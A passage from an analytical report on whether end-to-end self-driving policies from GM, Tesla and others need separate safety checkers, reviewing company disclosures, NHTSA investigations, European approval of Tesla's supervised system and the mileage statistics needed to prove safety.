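GM's position is between the other two. In *Compound AI* (March 2026), Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, compares four designs: a classical stack, a pure end-to-end policy, an end-to-end policy with guardrails, and the "compound" design that GM prefers. Agarwal says adding physical limits and traffic rules around an end-to-end policy makes it safer. But engineers still can't easily see how the policy decides or test its parts separately, and it still needs a great deal of training data.

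The argument is compatible with the Simplex pattern, in which a good checker lets developers use a controller they can't verify, because Simplex covers only the requirements that the checker enforces. A guardrail that checks stopping distances makes it less important to validate the policy's braking. It doesn't help with a closed lane or a stopped school bus, so developers have to show that the policy handles those situations on its own. Waymo's recalls suggest that requirements the checker doesn't enforce are a large part of driving.

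GM's compound design has three main parts:

- Shared encoders combine the sensor data into learned features, and perception decoders turn those features into readable tracks of other road users and a map.
- A trajectory generator receives both the readable outputs and the learned features.
- Guardrails check the resulting trajectory for physical limits, drivable space and safety margins.

In training, a reward based on the decoded objects and road boundaries penalises collisions and leaving the road. The design therefore trains the policy to follow rules and also enforces them while the car drives.

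The readable outputs make it easier to find out what went wrong, as the object list does in a classical stack. If the tracks include a pedestrian but the trajectory runs through that pedestrian, the generator made a bad plan and the guardrail should have rejected it.

But testing the parts separately can't validate the whole. The trajectory generator also receives learned features, so it can ignore an accurate track, much as UniAD can. The guardrail's tracks and map come from the same shared encoder features as the trajectory, which reintroduces the dark trailer problem. Agarwal doesn't mention a guardian with its own perception. GM's design may be easier to debug than Waymo's or Wayve's, but there is no evidence yet that its guardrail is more independent.

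Agarwal gives no test results, intervention rates or comparison with the same policy without guardrails. The post covers what Agarwal calls 99% of everyday driving and leaves rare situations to other research. Guardrails matter most in those rare situations, because a learned policy is weakest there.

GM plans to use the same architecture for products ranging from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars, with different sensors, capabilities and validation standards. Sharing the work saves money, and readable outputs give GM something to show regulators. But a guardrail that performs well with one car's sensors may miss hazards on a cheaper model with fewer sensors, so GM would need to measure its performance separately for each product.

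### The disclosures side by side

| Question | Waymo | Wayve | GM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the checker read? | Proposed trajectories; probably structured outputs of the policy's network | No separate checker described; the driving engine makes a safety map | Trajectories, plus decoded tracks and map |
| Is it separate? | Waymo says so; shared perception not specified | The safety map comes from the driving engine | Separate guardrail step, shared encoder |
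| Is it learned? | AI-based, with hard limits | Not specified for the safety map | Analytical rules that use learned perception |
| What can it do? | Act as a "hard backstop"; fallback not specified | Identify safe paths; power to veto not specified | Act directly on trajectories; fallback not specified |
| What evidence is public? | Crash record and recalls for the whole car, nothing for the layer alone | Demonstrations and test drives | Description of the design only |
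| What does the company gain? | Higher barriers for rivals | Easier licensing across cars and countries | One system for many products |

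## What is publicly known about supervision in Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the Level 2 system that Tesla sells to car owners. Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service on its self-driving software. The company has disclosed a good deal about the network that drives these cars, but much less about whether any other onboard system can override it.

### Which sources deserve most trust

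| Kind of source | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents filed with regulators | US regulators can fine Tesla for incomplete answers | Tesla writes them to win approval or end an inquiry, and can ask to keep parts secret |
| Recorded talks by Tesla's engineers | First-hand, and anyone can check the recording | Simplified, and partly meant to attract recruits |
| Patents | Often detailed | Describe a design the company may never have put in a car |
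| Owners and analysts | Can show how the car behaves | Can't see which part of the software caused the behaviour |

Some websites claim that hand-written rules override Tesla's network. Tesla describes no such override in its filing to European regulators, and neither does Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, in three recorded talks. This doesn't prove that no override exists, because each talk lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to cover all the software in a car.

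### One network with optional outputs

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer-vision workshop in Honolulu, Elluswamy (2025) said that one large network takes in camera video and other data and outputs the car's next action. The car no longer has an explicit perception step that finds vehicles and road boundaries. Engineers can still prompt the network to output objects, traffic lights, signs, road boundaries, 3D occupancy (which parts of the surrounding space are filled) or a plain-language explanation. Elluswamy called these outputs auxiliary and said they can help the network learn the right actions, but only the control actions matter in the car.

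Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens, the small units of data that a network processes. The network reduces them to roughly two, the next steering command and the next acceleration. At a conference in February 2026, Elluswamy said the car issues commands 36 times a second, or about every 28 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 39 centimetres between commands.

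It is unclear how far ahead a checker could look in this design. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for a European exemption, refers to a "driving trajectory" and not just to the next command. A checker that receives a trajectory can examine several seconds of planned driving, while one that receives only the next command is limited to the recovery test of the Simplex pattern.

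Both tests need a scene description, and Tesla's cars may not always produce one. Elluswamy said in February that engineers can attach the extra outputs during training and detach them in the car, because producing them all takes too long. A checker can't use the detached outputs while the car is driving.

### What the guarantees amount to

In Honolulu, Elluswamy said the auxiliary outputs give "some guarantees around the safety of the entire system". At a workshop in Denver in June 2026, he gave the example of a road blocked by cones, where the model reasons that the car can't go straight on and needs another route. If the car drove around the cones instead, an engineer could read the reasoning to check whether the model had recognized that the road was closed.

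This is a useful way to debug the network, but it doesn't stop the car from driving around the cones. To stop the car, the network would have to produce its reasoning while the car is driving, and another component would have to compare that reasoning with the planned action and be able to reject the action. Elluswamy describes no such component. The reasoning may also have little influence on the driving, as Manalu and colleagues found in other models, and the auxiliary outputs miss what the network misses, as in the dark trailer example.

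The talks make a stronger case for the policy itself. In one recording, the car ahead loses control and slides out of the lane towards a barrier. FSD requests braking of about 4 m/s² before that car hits the barrier and bounces back. A checker that assumes other cars hold their speed and direction would have predicted that the sliding car would keep moving out of the way, so the policy was more cautious than such a checker would have been. But the checker would also have allowed the braking, so the example is not an argument against having one.

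### Explicit checks in the simulator

Tesla can use explicit rules in training. After the February talk, someone asked whether Tesla penalises collisions in its simulator, a network that generates camera video in response to the policy's steering and braking. Elluswamy said it does, and that the penalty can come from a model or from "explicit collision checks". None of the three talks mentions such a check in the car.

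Tesla also uses the simulator to test software before release. Engineers replay an old mistake, such as passing too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and see whether the new software leaves more room. In the replay that Elluswamy showed in February, the simulator had left out a stop sign. He said the sign wasn't the important detail, which is fair for a test about a pedestrian, but a test of whether the car obeys traffic signs would depend on it.

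Tesla trains the simulator on the same driving data as the policy, so a hazard missing from the data may be missing from both. Elluswamy says the simulator can use information the policy doesn't receive, which lets engineers verify the two networks independently. This only partly answers the concern, because extra information about recorded scenes doesn't add unrecorded ones.

### Two computers running the same networks

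Elluswamy said in June that each car has two of Tesla's own processors, with redundant power supplies, communication and sensor inputs. Each processor runs a copy of the neural networks, and the copies "sort of cross check each other". If one processor fails, the other can drive the car.

Having a second processor protects well against random hardware faults. Suppose each processor fails once in 100,000 hours, and the car needs one minute to reach a safe place after the first failure. The chance that the second processor fails during that minute is one in six million.

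The two copies don't protect against blind spots, because both miss the same trailer and the cross-check detects no disagreement.

| Fault | Effect on the two processors | Does the pair help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One processor or its power supply fails | One stops | Yes, the other takes over |
| A memory error corrupts one calculation | Their outputs differ | Yes, if the car can tell which is wrong |
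| Mud covers a camera lens | Both receive the same bad image | No |
| Both copies contain the same software bug | Both make the same mistake | No |
| The trailer looks like empty road to the network | Both miss it | No |

If the two processors command different steering, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A third processor would allow a majority vote. With only two, the car needs other information, such as an error report from one of them, and Elluswamy doesn't explain how the car resolves a disagreement.

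He also said that Tesla uses both processors to provide "higher levels of intelligence" when both are working. A car that has lost one may therefore drive less well when it needs to reach a safe place. The link between processors can also cause problems. In the 2021 recall described earlier, two chips stopped communicating and some cars braked unnecessarily.

### Speed and cornering limits in the European dossier

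The dossier supports exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a supervising driver. Tesla argues that FSD is incompatible with deterministic, rules-based regulations because it learned to drive by imitating people and its trajectory comes from "a continuous probabilistic optimization". Tesla also objects that the regulation restricts what the system may do and under what conditions.

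The first argument doesn't rule out a deterministic guardrail, because the network issues one definite command however it weighs its options, and a checker can compare that command with a fixed limit. The argument better explains why Tesla can't promise in advance that the network will keep to a prescribed manoeuvre.

One of the exemptions would let FSD corner harder than the regulation allows. Tesla writes that the system already "rarely exceeds" the regulatory limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration. In Tesla's figures for North America from June to September 2025, FSD reached or exceeded that value 365 times per 1,000 miles of non-highway driving, or about once every 2.7 miles. Human drivers of comparable Teslas did so more than twice as often. The North American software evidently had no hard limit at 3 m/s², although it may have had a higher one.

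Another exemption concerns FSD's maximum speed setting, which Tesla wants the software to be able to raise above the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is moving faster. Tesla checked 680 European samples in which the software had done this and found that the car slightly exceeded the median speed of nearby traffic in only 12. But every sample included at least one other vehicle travelling in the same direction, so the study doesn't cover empty roads. The dossier doesn't specify whether the setting is a limit that separate software enforces or an input that the network has learned to follow.

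### Emergency braking while FSD drives

Tesla lists automatic emergency braking among its cars' active safety features and counts how often it activates under FSD, which is the dossier's one strong hint of a guardrail. From January to October 2025, Tesla recorded 67,434 activations in 1.91 billion FSD miles in North America, about one every 28,000 miles.

If FSD was driving, each activation means that the emergency system predicted an imminent collision on the policy's course. Some activations may have prevented a crash, and others may have been false interventions. Tesla gives no rule for attributing activations to FSD, so some may have happened after the driver took over. Tesla does give a rule for collisions, which counts any that happen within five seconds of FSD being active.

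Tesla interprets a low activation rate as a sign of fewer near misses. That is reasonable when the emergency system detects the hazards. But if it relies on the same cameras and similar networks as the policy, both may miss the dark trailer, and the car would crash without an activation being recorded. Tesla doesn't explain in the dossier whether emergency braking has its own perception or uses the same thresholds when FSD is driving. According to a profile published with the transcript of Elluswamy's June talk, the end-to-end system enabled emergency braking for crossing vehicles, which would suggest some overlap. But the profile is a website's summary, not a technical description from Tesla.

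In Europe, trained Tesla staff drove with as little human input as possible, so those activations are more likely to have happened under FSD's control. On small local roads, they recorded 37 in 54,000 miles, or about one every 1,500 miles. The activations were clustered, with a day-to-day variance about six times the mean. For independent random events, the two would be roughly equal. One difficult location or one faulty software version could produce that pattern. Tesla notes the small sample and a change of software version during the test.

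Tesla also says the system may abort "on its own shortly before impact". This is the opposite of a fallback, since it leaves the driver in a dangerous situation with almost no time to react. The dossier doesn't give the cause or frequency of these aborts.

### The driver as the main check

Tesla states explicitly that a person supervises the policy. It writes in the dossier that judging FSD only by how well it performs manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". The design also relies on driver monitoring, limits that depend on the situation, driver education and on-screen warnings. The driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the product's safety doesn't depend on the network driving flawlessly.

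The monitoring system uses a cabin camera and the force on the steering wheel to judge whether the driver is paying attention. Its warnings escalate to a demand to take over immediately, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. The driver's inattention triggers this fallback, so an attentive driver who fails to notice the trailer will not set it off.

Tesla wants FSD to be allowed to start a manoeuvre even when the monitoring system has just warned the driver. It supports this request with data from 513 million lane changes in North America over two months. The driver had received a warning in the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of them (about 13 million), and the warning was to look at the road in 0.6% (about 3 million). In those 3 million cases, the driver, who is the main check on the driving policy, may not have been watching the road.

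A driver can also override the software when the software is right. According to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), investigators found that the driver of a Tesla that killed a woman in her home had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

The driver also needs to know when the cameras can't see. FSD has a "degradation detection system" that is meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of failures of this system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, 2026). In July the agency demanded an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Electrek links the request to Tesla's decision to remove radar from its cars. We can't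 tell from the document's title alone what Tesla's engineers found.

### PE25012: red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened PE25012, its inquiry into FSD's traffic violations, on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a federal reporting order and four media reports. They describe cars running red lights, entering opposing lanes and going straight on from turn-only lanes.

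The agency is investigating whether FSD breaks traffic law and whether it fails to give the driver adequate warning of what it is about to do. Four of the agency's 11 requests directly concern supervision.

| Request | What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | A timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the system perceived and planned | Whether the car missed a red light or detected it and drove on |
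| 7 | Every alert that FSD gives when it may be breaking a traffic law, and how long after detection | Whether any software recognises a violation as it happens |
| 10 | The system's design, including conflicts between its map and its perception, and between its display and its plan | Which information prevails, and possibly whether anything checks the plan |
| 11 | Whether an attentive driver can intervene adequately | Whether the human check is good enough |

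The timelines would help to identify the right remedy, because a simple rule could have relied on the network's own output only if that output had correctly shown the red light. The answer on alerts could be just as useful, because software that can recognise a violation in time to warn the driver could also block the manoeuvre.

A driver supervising FSD may have very little time to notice a mistake. Suppose the car approaches a red light at 50 km/h. A comfortable stop at 3 m/s² has to begin 32 metres before the line, and an emergency stop at 7 m/s² 14 metres before it. Until the car passes the first point without slowing, the driver has no reason to suspect anything. The car reaches the second point 1.3 seconds later, so a driver who takes one second to react has 0.3 seconds to notice that it isn't braking. An early and accurate display of the car's intention would give the driver more time,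 but a display that showed a planned stop while the car drove on would be worse than no display.

Most of what is known about Tesla's response is procedural. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but that month NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them to 23 February. Asianet Newsable reports that Tesla had said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla also said that its keyword searches had returned many unrelated records, so the figure isn't a count of violations. On 4 March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to answer a request about software changes. The inquiry was then still a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis. The extension memos contain none of Tesla's answers on design, alerts or the driver's ability to intervene.

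Some of those answers may never become public, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to treat information as confidential if it also files a redacted public version and gives its reasons. Tesla did this in another NHTSA file, where its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers all the marked information in a submission about eight reported incidents. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators wrote that Tesla is the only company reporting under the federal order that regularly redacts the details of crashes involving FSD.

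### When nobody can take over

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. It started rides without monitors on 22 January 2026, using the same FSD software that NHTSA was investigating for traffic violations, according to Electrek (2026). By June 2026, the unsupervised service also covered Houston and Dallas.

On 3 September, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger can't reach for the wheel or the brake pedal, as one in principle could in an ordinary Tesla. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns an audit of how Tesla certified the cars under federal safety standards, including whether it treated some standards as inapplicable.

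Elluswamy said in February that the safety monitors were gone, but he didn't describe any new component that does their job. In his talks, he describes the driverless cars as relying on the same kind of network, and his evidence consists of examples of what the network can do. In one clip from the driverless fleet, the car swerves around cyclists who fall into its path. A guardrail that could only brake would not have produced that manoeuvre. But a company chooses which clips to show, so the clips can't establish how often the network fails.

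Some of the supervised car's protections could carry over to a car without a driver. The second processor can take over after a hardware fault, with or without a driver. Emergency braking could also work in an empty car. The controlled stop for an unresponsive driver could become a general fallback if the software could also trigger it for other reasons. Degradation detection would have to change more. With nobody to receive a warning about fog, the car would have to slow down or stop by itself.

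Remote staff can help a driverless car stuck at a road closure, as Waymo's do, but they would be too slow to respond if a pedestrian stepped out 15 metres ahead, so the car must handle sudden dangers with its onboard systems alone.

If FSD's results depend on an attentive driver, as Tesla maintains in its dossier's argument about safety pillars, the supervised record doesn't show how the network would perform in robotaxis without one. The driverless fleet's record would be better evidence. Electrek counted at least 14 reported incidents in Austin by February 2026, but it found that Tesla had redacted every crash description, so outsiders can't tell whether better perception or a simple rule would have prevented the incidents.

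The latest complaint is about speed limits, which are among the simplest rules to enforce. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petitioner alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones, citing three videos. NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition, and had no reports of crashes. If the allegation is true, the logs would show whether the cars failed to detect the lower limit, or detected it but had no effective cap on their speed.

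### Stated, inferred and still open

Tesla or Elluswamy has stated that:

- One network produces the control actions, and its object lists, occupancy and explanations are auxiliary.
- Two processors run copies of the networks and cross-check each other.
- Tesla can use explicit collision checks to penalise the policy in simulation.
- The supervised product depends on driver monitoring and human takeover as well as on the network.

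It is reasonable to infer that:

- The two processors share the network's blind spots.
- Emergency braking sometimes acts on a course that FSD has chosen.
- The North American software had no hard limit on sideways acceleration at 3 m/s² in mid-2025.
- Most of the protection against the policy's mistakes in a supervised car comes from the driver.

The filings and talks leave open:

- Whether anything besides emergency braking can reject the network's commands.
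- Whether emergency braking has its own perception.
- What the car does when its two processors disagree.
- What Tesla told NHTSA about the driver's time to intervene, and what became of PE25012 after the April deadline.
- Which onboard component, if any, is meant to catch the policy's mistakes when nobody is driving.

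## Can an end-to-end policy be approved without a separate guardian?

Tesla already carries passengers in driverless cars and has not described any component that does the safety monitor's job. Neither the law nor the car industry's safety standards rule out a pure end-to-end policy, so the common objection that one "cannot be certified" depends on whether anyone can gather enough evidence that it is safe.

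### Four sets of rules

| Rules | What they cover | What the manufacturer has to show | Separate checker required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 171 | Assistance systems with a supervising driver | The system stays within set limits and monitors the driver | No |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Automated driving at Level 3 and above | The system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human | No |
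| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | No |
| US federal law | All new cars | The car meets federal equipment standards, as certified by the manufacturer | No |

Regulation 185 matters most for driverless cars. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

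Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the regulation sets no fixed test procedures. The manufacturer submits a safety case, and the authority reviews it along with the company's system for managing safety. The car must have a safe fallback strategy, but the manufacturer chooses the design because the regulation is what Gardner (2026) calls "technology-neutral" and "performance-based". An authority could still reject a safety case for lacking a separate check on the policy, but only if it found the evidence unconvincing.

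The UK act sets a similar standard, careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations, which could still require a checker. The US has no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. Manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA investigates afterwards, although states such as California require permits.

### Tesla's route through Article 39

Regulation 171 fit Tesla's supervised system less well because it contains specific limits. Gouweleeuw and Mostert, two officials at RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, write in their June 2026 slides, *ADAS L2 developments*, that end-to-end systems sometimes "cannot practically be bound by specific limits" and that traditional tests are hard to repeat with them.

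The point about testing is sound. A network that stops for a dummy pedestrian on one run may respond differently when the light or the approach changes slightly, so passing once proves little. The point about limits is weaker because a guardrail can still enforce a fixed limit. Tesla's version of that point in the dossier is weak for the same reason.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict, describe measures that make the vehicle at least as safe as the rules would, and present test results to prove it. The article doesn't require a separate guardian.

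Tesla approached RDW in late 2024. Electrek (2026) reports that the test programme covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and over 4,500 track scenarios, and that Tesla documented compliance with more than 400 requirements. RDW also did its own testing, which its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes as more than 1,000 test runs over 3,000 hours. RDW approved FSD Supervised for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026.

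In its announcement, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, RDW was calling it "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires. RDW gave the same reason both times, the strict and continuous monitoring of the driver.

The approval doesn't show that RDW accepted a policy with no checker. RDW reviews the manufacturer's safety concept as part of its process, so its engineers may know of components that Tesla hasn't made public. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

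Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval, and nearly a dozen have. EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that the draft agenda for the December 15 meeting is the first to mention a vote.

Tesla has already made concessions, including renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Drivers could originally let it exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a 10% margin in November. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the highest permitted speed from 75 to 55 km/h and the braking distance at a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 31 to about 17 metres. At least one numerical limit can therefore apply to an end-to-end system, although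 it isn't public whether separate software enforces it.

The vote also matters to other manufacturers because EU authorisation would oblige the Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171, as the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, points out. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects the changes to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology.

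### A guardian in the driver's seat

The European approval depends on the driver acting as the guardian. Jukka Juhola, a specialist at Traficom, says the system's "primary means of risk management" is monitoring and intervention by the driver. According to Just Auto, an Estonian official said the country had approved the system because drivers remain responsible.

Approval of a supervised system can't show that its policy would be safe without a driver, because the crash rate depends on both the policy and the driver. Suppose the supervised car has one serious crash per 5 million miles. The policy might make a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles, with the driver catching 99% of them, or every 500,000 miles, with the driver catching 90%. The crash rate is the same in both cases, but without a driver the first policy would be ten times as dangerous as the second.

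The two cases also fall under different rules. Tesla's exemption is from the rules for driver assistance, but a driverless car would need approval under Regulation 185 or the EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

Even for the supervised system, regulators have doubts about the driver as a safeguard. Traficom notes that a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to grip it before steering, possibly while the system is turning it. In the US, a congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after video showed 43 Tesla drivers asleep. The European software is different, so the video doesn't show that monitoring fails there, but European regulators are relying on the same kind of safeguard.

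### What the safety standards ask of a learned component

Four documents are most relevant. Companies generally follow them voluntarily or because customers insist, and none requires a separate guardian.

| Standard | What it covers | What it asks of a learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Clear safety requirements, traced through design and testing, with stricter methods for greater risks |
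| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough | A search for the conditions that cause failures, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, suitable data, testing, and monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including driverless vehicles | A complete safety case that covers machine learning and is open to independent assessment |

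ISO 26262 is poorly suited to learned behaviour. Engineers can test every line of the code that runs a network without finding out whether the network detects the dark trailer, because the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of trained parameters. The standard still applies to this code, the chips and the operating system. It also lets engineers divide a demanding requirement between a learned function and a verified checker, provided the two are sufficiently independent.

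ISO 21448 covers the trailer itself. The developer would have to identify unlit vehicles at night as a condition that can cause a failure, test for it, and argue that few dangerous conditions remain undiscovered. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the data, including whether the training set contains enough unlit vehicles and whether the test set is separate from it.

A policy without a guardian could in principle satisfy these standards, since none of them rules out learned components. But ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both require evidence about situations that nobody has listed. A guardian can supply part of that evidence if its check works for obstacles of any kind. Without one, the developer has to show that the policy itself handles unexpected situations, which raises the question of how much driving that would take.

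### Where the 300 million miles come from

Human drivers in the US cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. Suppose a developer wants to show that a driverless car's rate of fatal crashes is below one per 100 million miles. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

For 95% confidence, a car at the limit must have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test by luck:

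$$e^{-\lambda n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

This is the rule of three. With $\lambda$ at one per 100 million miles, the car must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

A car that is safer than required can easily fail this test. A car with half the permitted rate of fatal crashes has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without one, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

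How long it takes to drive 300 million miles depends on the fleet. Tesla's North American customers drove about 704 million miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the third quarter of 2025, according to its dossier. At that rate, they covered 300 million miles in under six weeks, but a driver supervised all of those miles. Reuters (2026) put Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin at about 50 cars in May 2026. If each car drove 150 miles a day, that fleet would need about 110 years. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles would fall just short even if no crash had been fatal.

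The miles also have to come from comparable software. A retrained network may drive better on average and still mishandle a scene that its predecessor handled well. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), from the UN forum WP.29, states that AI updates shouldn't significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating vehicle AI through the manufacturer's internal processes instead. GlobalAutoRegs describes this as a way to avoid re-approving each model update. It would be practical for companies that update often, but someone would still have to justify counting the old network's miles towards the new one's record.

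Developers can get a result sooner by measuring more frequent events. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had an injury crash about once every 263,000 miles, so a fleet can show a lower rate by driving about 790,000 miles without one. Tesla's European test fleet drove 793,000 miles with no collisions that Tesla attributes to FSD's performance. This is useful evidence about ordinary crashes, although trained staff supervised throughout. It gives little information about fatal crashes, which are hundreds of times rarer and can have different causes.

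The same calculation applies to the scripted part of Tesla's European evidence. Tesla reports more than 230,000 encounters with traffic lights, crossings, roundabouts and similar features in six cities, with no safety-critical events. The rule of three puts the rate of such events below about one in 77,000 encounters. A robotaxi that passed 500 such features a day would pass 77,000 in about five months.

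### What Tesla's fleet statistics can support

Tesla's strongest figures in the dossier compare North American cars driving on FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. The cars on FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road. Tesla compared them separately for each road type, so the result doesn't simply reflect heavier use of FSD on motorways.

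Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. It warns readers not to treat the figures as causal estimates. The gap could be large. Suppose that, on one type of road, there is one collision per million miles in easy conditions and five in hard ones, whoever is driving. If drivers use FSD for 90% easy miles, while manual driving is only 60% easy, the rates are

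$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2.6$$

FSD would then appear 46% safer without being any safer. That could explain the 40% reduction Tesla found on small local roads, but not the 69% reduction on arterial roads, because with these numbers the apparent reduction would be only 62% even if drivers never used FSD in hard conditions. Some real benefit is therefore plausible, but it would come from the driver and the software together.

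Tesla's public safety claims are much weaker evidence than the dossier. Reuters found that the company had compared Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed with US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a category that includes many milder ones. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, reran the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. This change alone cut Tesla's claimed advantage in distance between crashes from ten times to about three times.

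Benedetti doesn't conclude that FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other problems. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, so the comparison partly reflects newer safety equipment. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was active within the five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla doesn't count the crash.

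Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated these criticisms in their June 2026 letter to NHTSA and added that Tesla's count depends on data the car transmits, and that a severe crash can destroy the transmitter. Markey's office also points out that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the agency can't calculate crash rates from its own reports.

Not all of these objections apply to the dossier. It mainly compares Teslas with similar safety equipment, which largely removes the problem of vehicle age. The objection about the five-second window does apply, and the one about lost transmissions probably does too.

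It is also unclear how much any of this influenced the Dutch decision. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla had sent RDW a link to its public safety report and shown Swedish officials the claim of seven times fewer crashes. RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims" and said it had compared recent Teslas without FSD with test cars that had driven in Europe on FSD. If the test cars had trained drivers and the others had ordinary owners, that comparison has a selection problem too.

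RDW also warns that the US and European versions of the software aren't directly comparable. This equally weakens Tesla's use of its American record in the dossier and ETSC's argument from US investigations into red-light violations and poor visibility. The best evidence on the European version will come from European roads, where RDW has required monthly reports instead of annual ones. By June, Dutch owners had driven 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) without what RDW considers a relevant incident. That is about a twentieth of the distance needed for the fatality test.

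The robotaxis' own record is the relevant one for driverless operation. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, reported in February that their crash rate was four times that of human drivers by Tesla's benchmark. The ratio is uncertain because the fleet was small and Tesla had redacted the details, but the supervised fleet's good record didn't automatically carry over to the robotaxis.

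### The case for a guardian

Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, has long argued for separating the part that drives from the part that keeps the car safe. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), he and Michael Wagner observe that testing a complete vehicle can't reveal enough rare failures, and that a learned system has no readable design for engineers to review. They propose a version of the Simplex pattern, in which engineers apply established software safety methods to a simple monitor and accept weaker assurance for the rest of the system.

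Mobileye reaches a similar conclusion by calculating how many miles of driving a developer would need. In their paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours, about a thousand times better than human drivers. At 30 miles an hour, that is one per 30 billion miles, and by the rule of three a developer would need 90 billion miles to demonstrate it. They add that each change to the planning software would require new data, because other drivers respond to how the car behaves. They propose proving that the planning rules are safe and using data only to validate perception.

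Mobileye chose the target itself, and it is much stricter than the legal standard of a careful and competent driver. The argument about updates holds for any target, though. A fixed check still protects the car after developers retrain the policy, but a record of safe miles applies only to the network that drove them.

### Do the replies succeed?

Supporters of end-to-end driving reply that a guardian also depends on learned perception. This rules out any claim that a guardian makes the whole car provably safe, because the proof assumes that the list of obstacles is correct. A guardian with its own sensors may still catch some of the policy's mistakes, but the objection is serious for a guardian that shares the policy's encoder.

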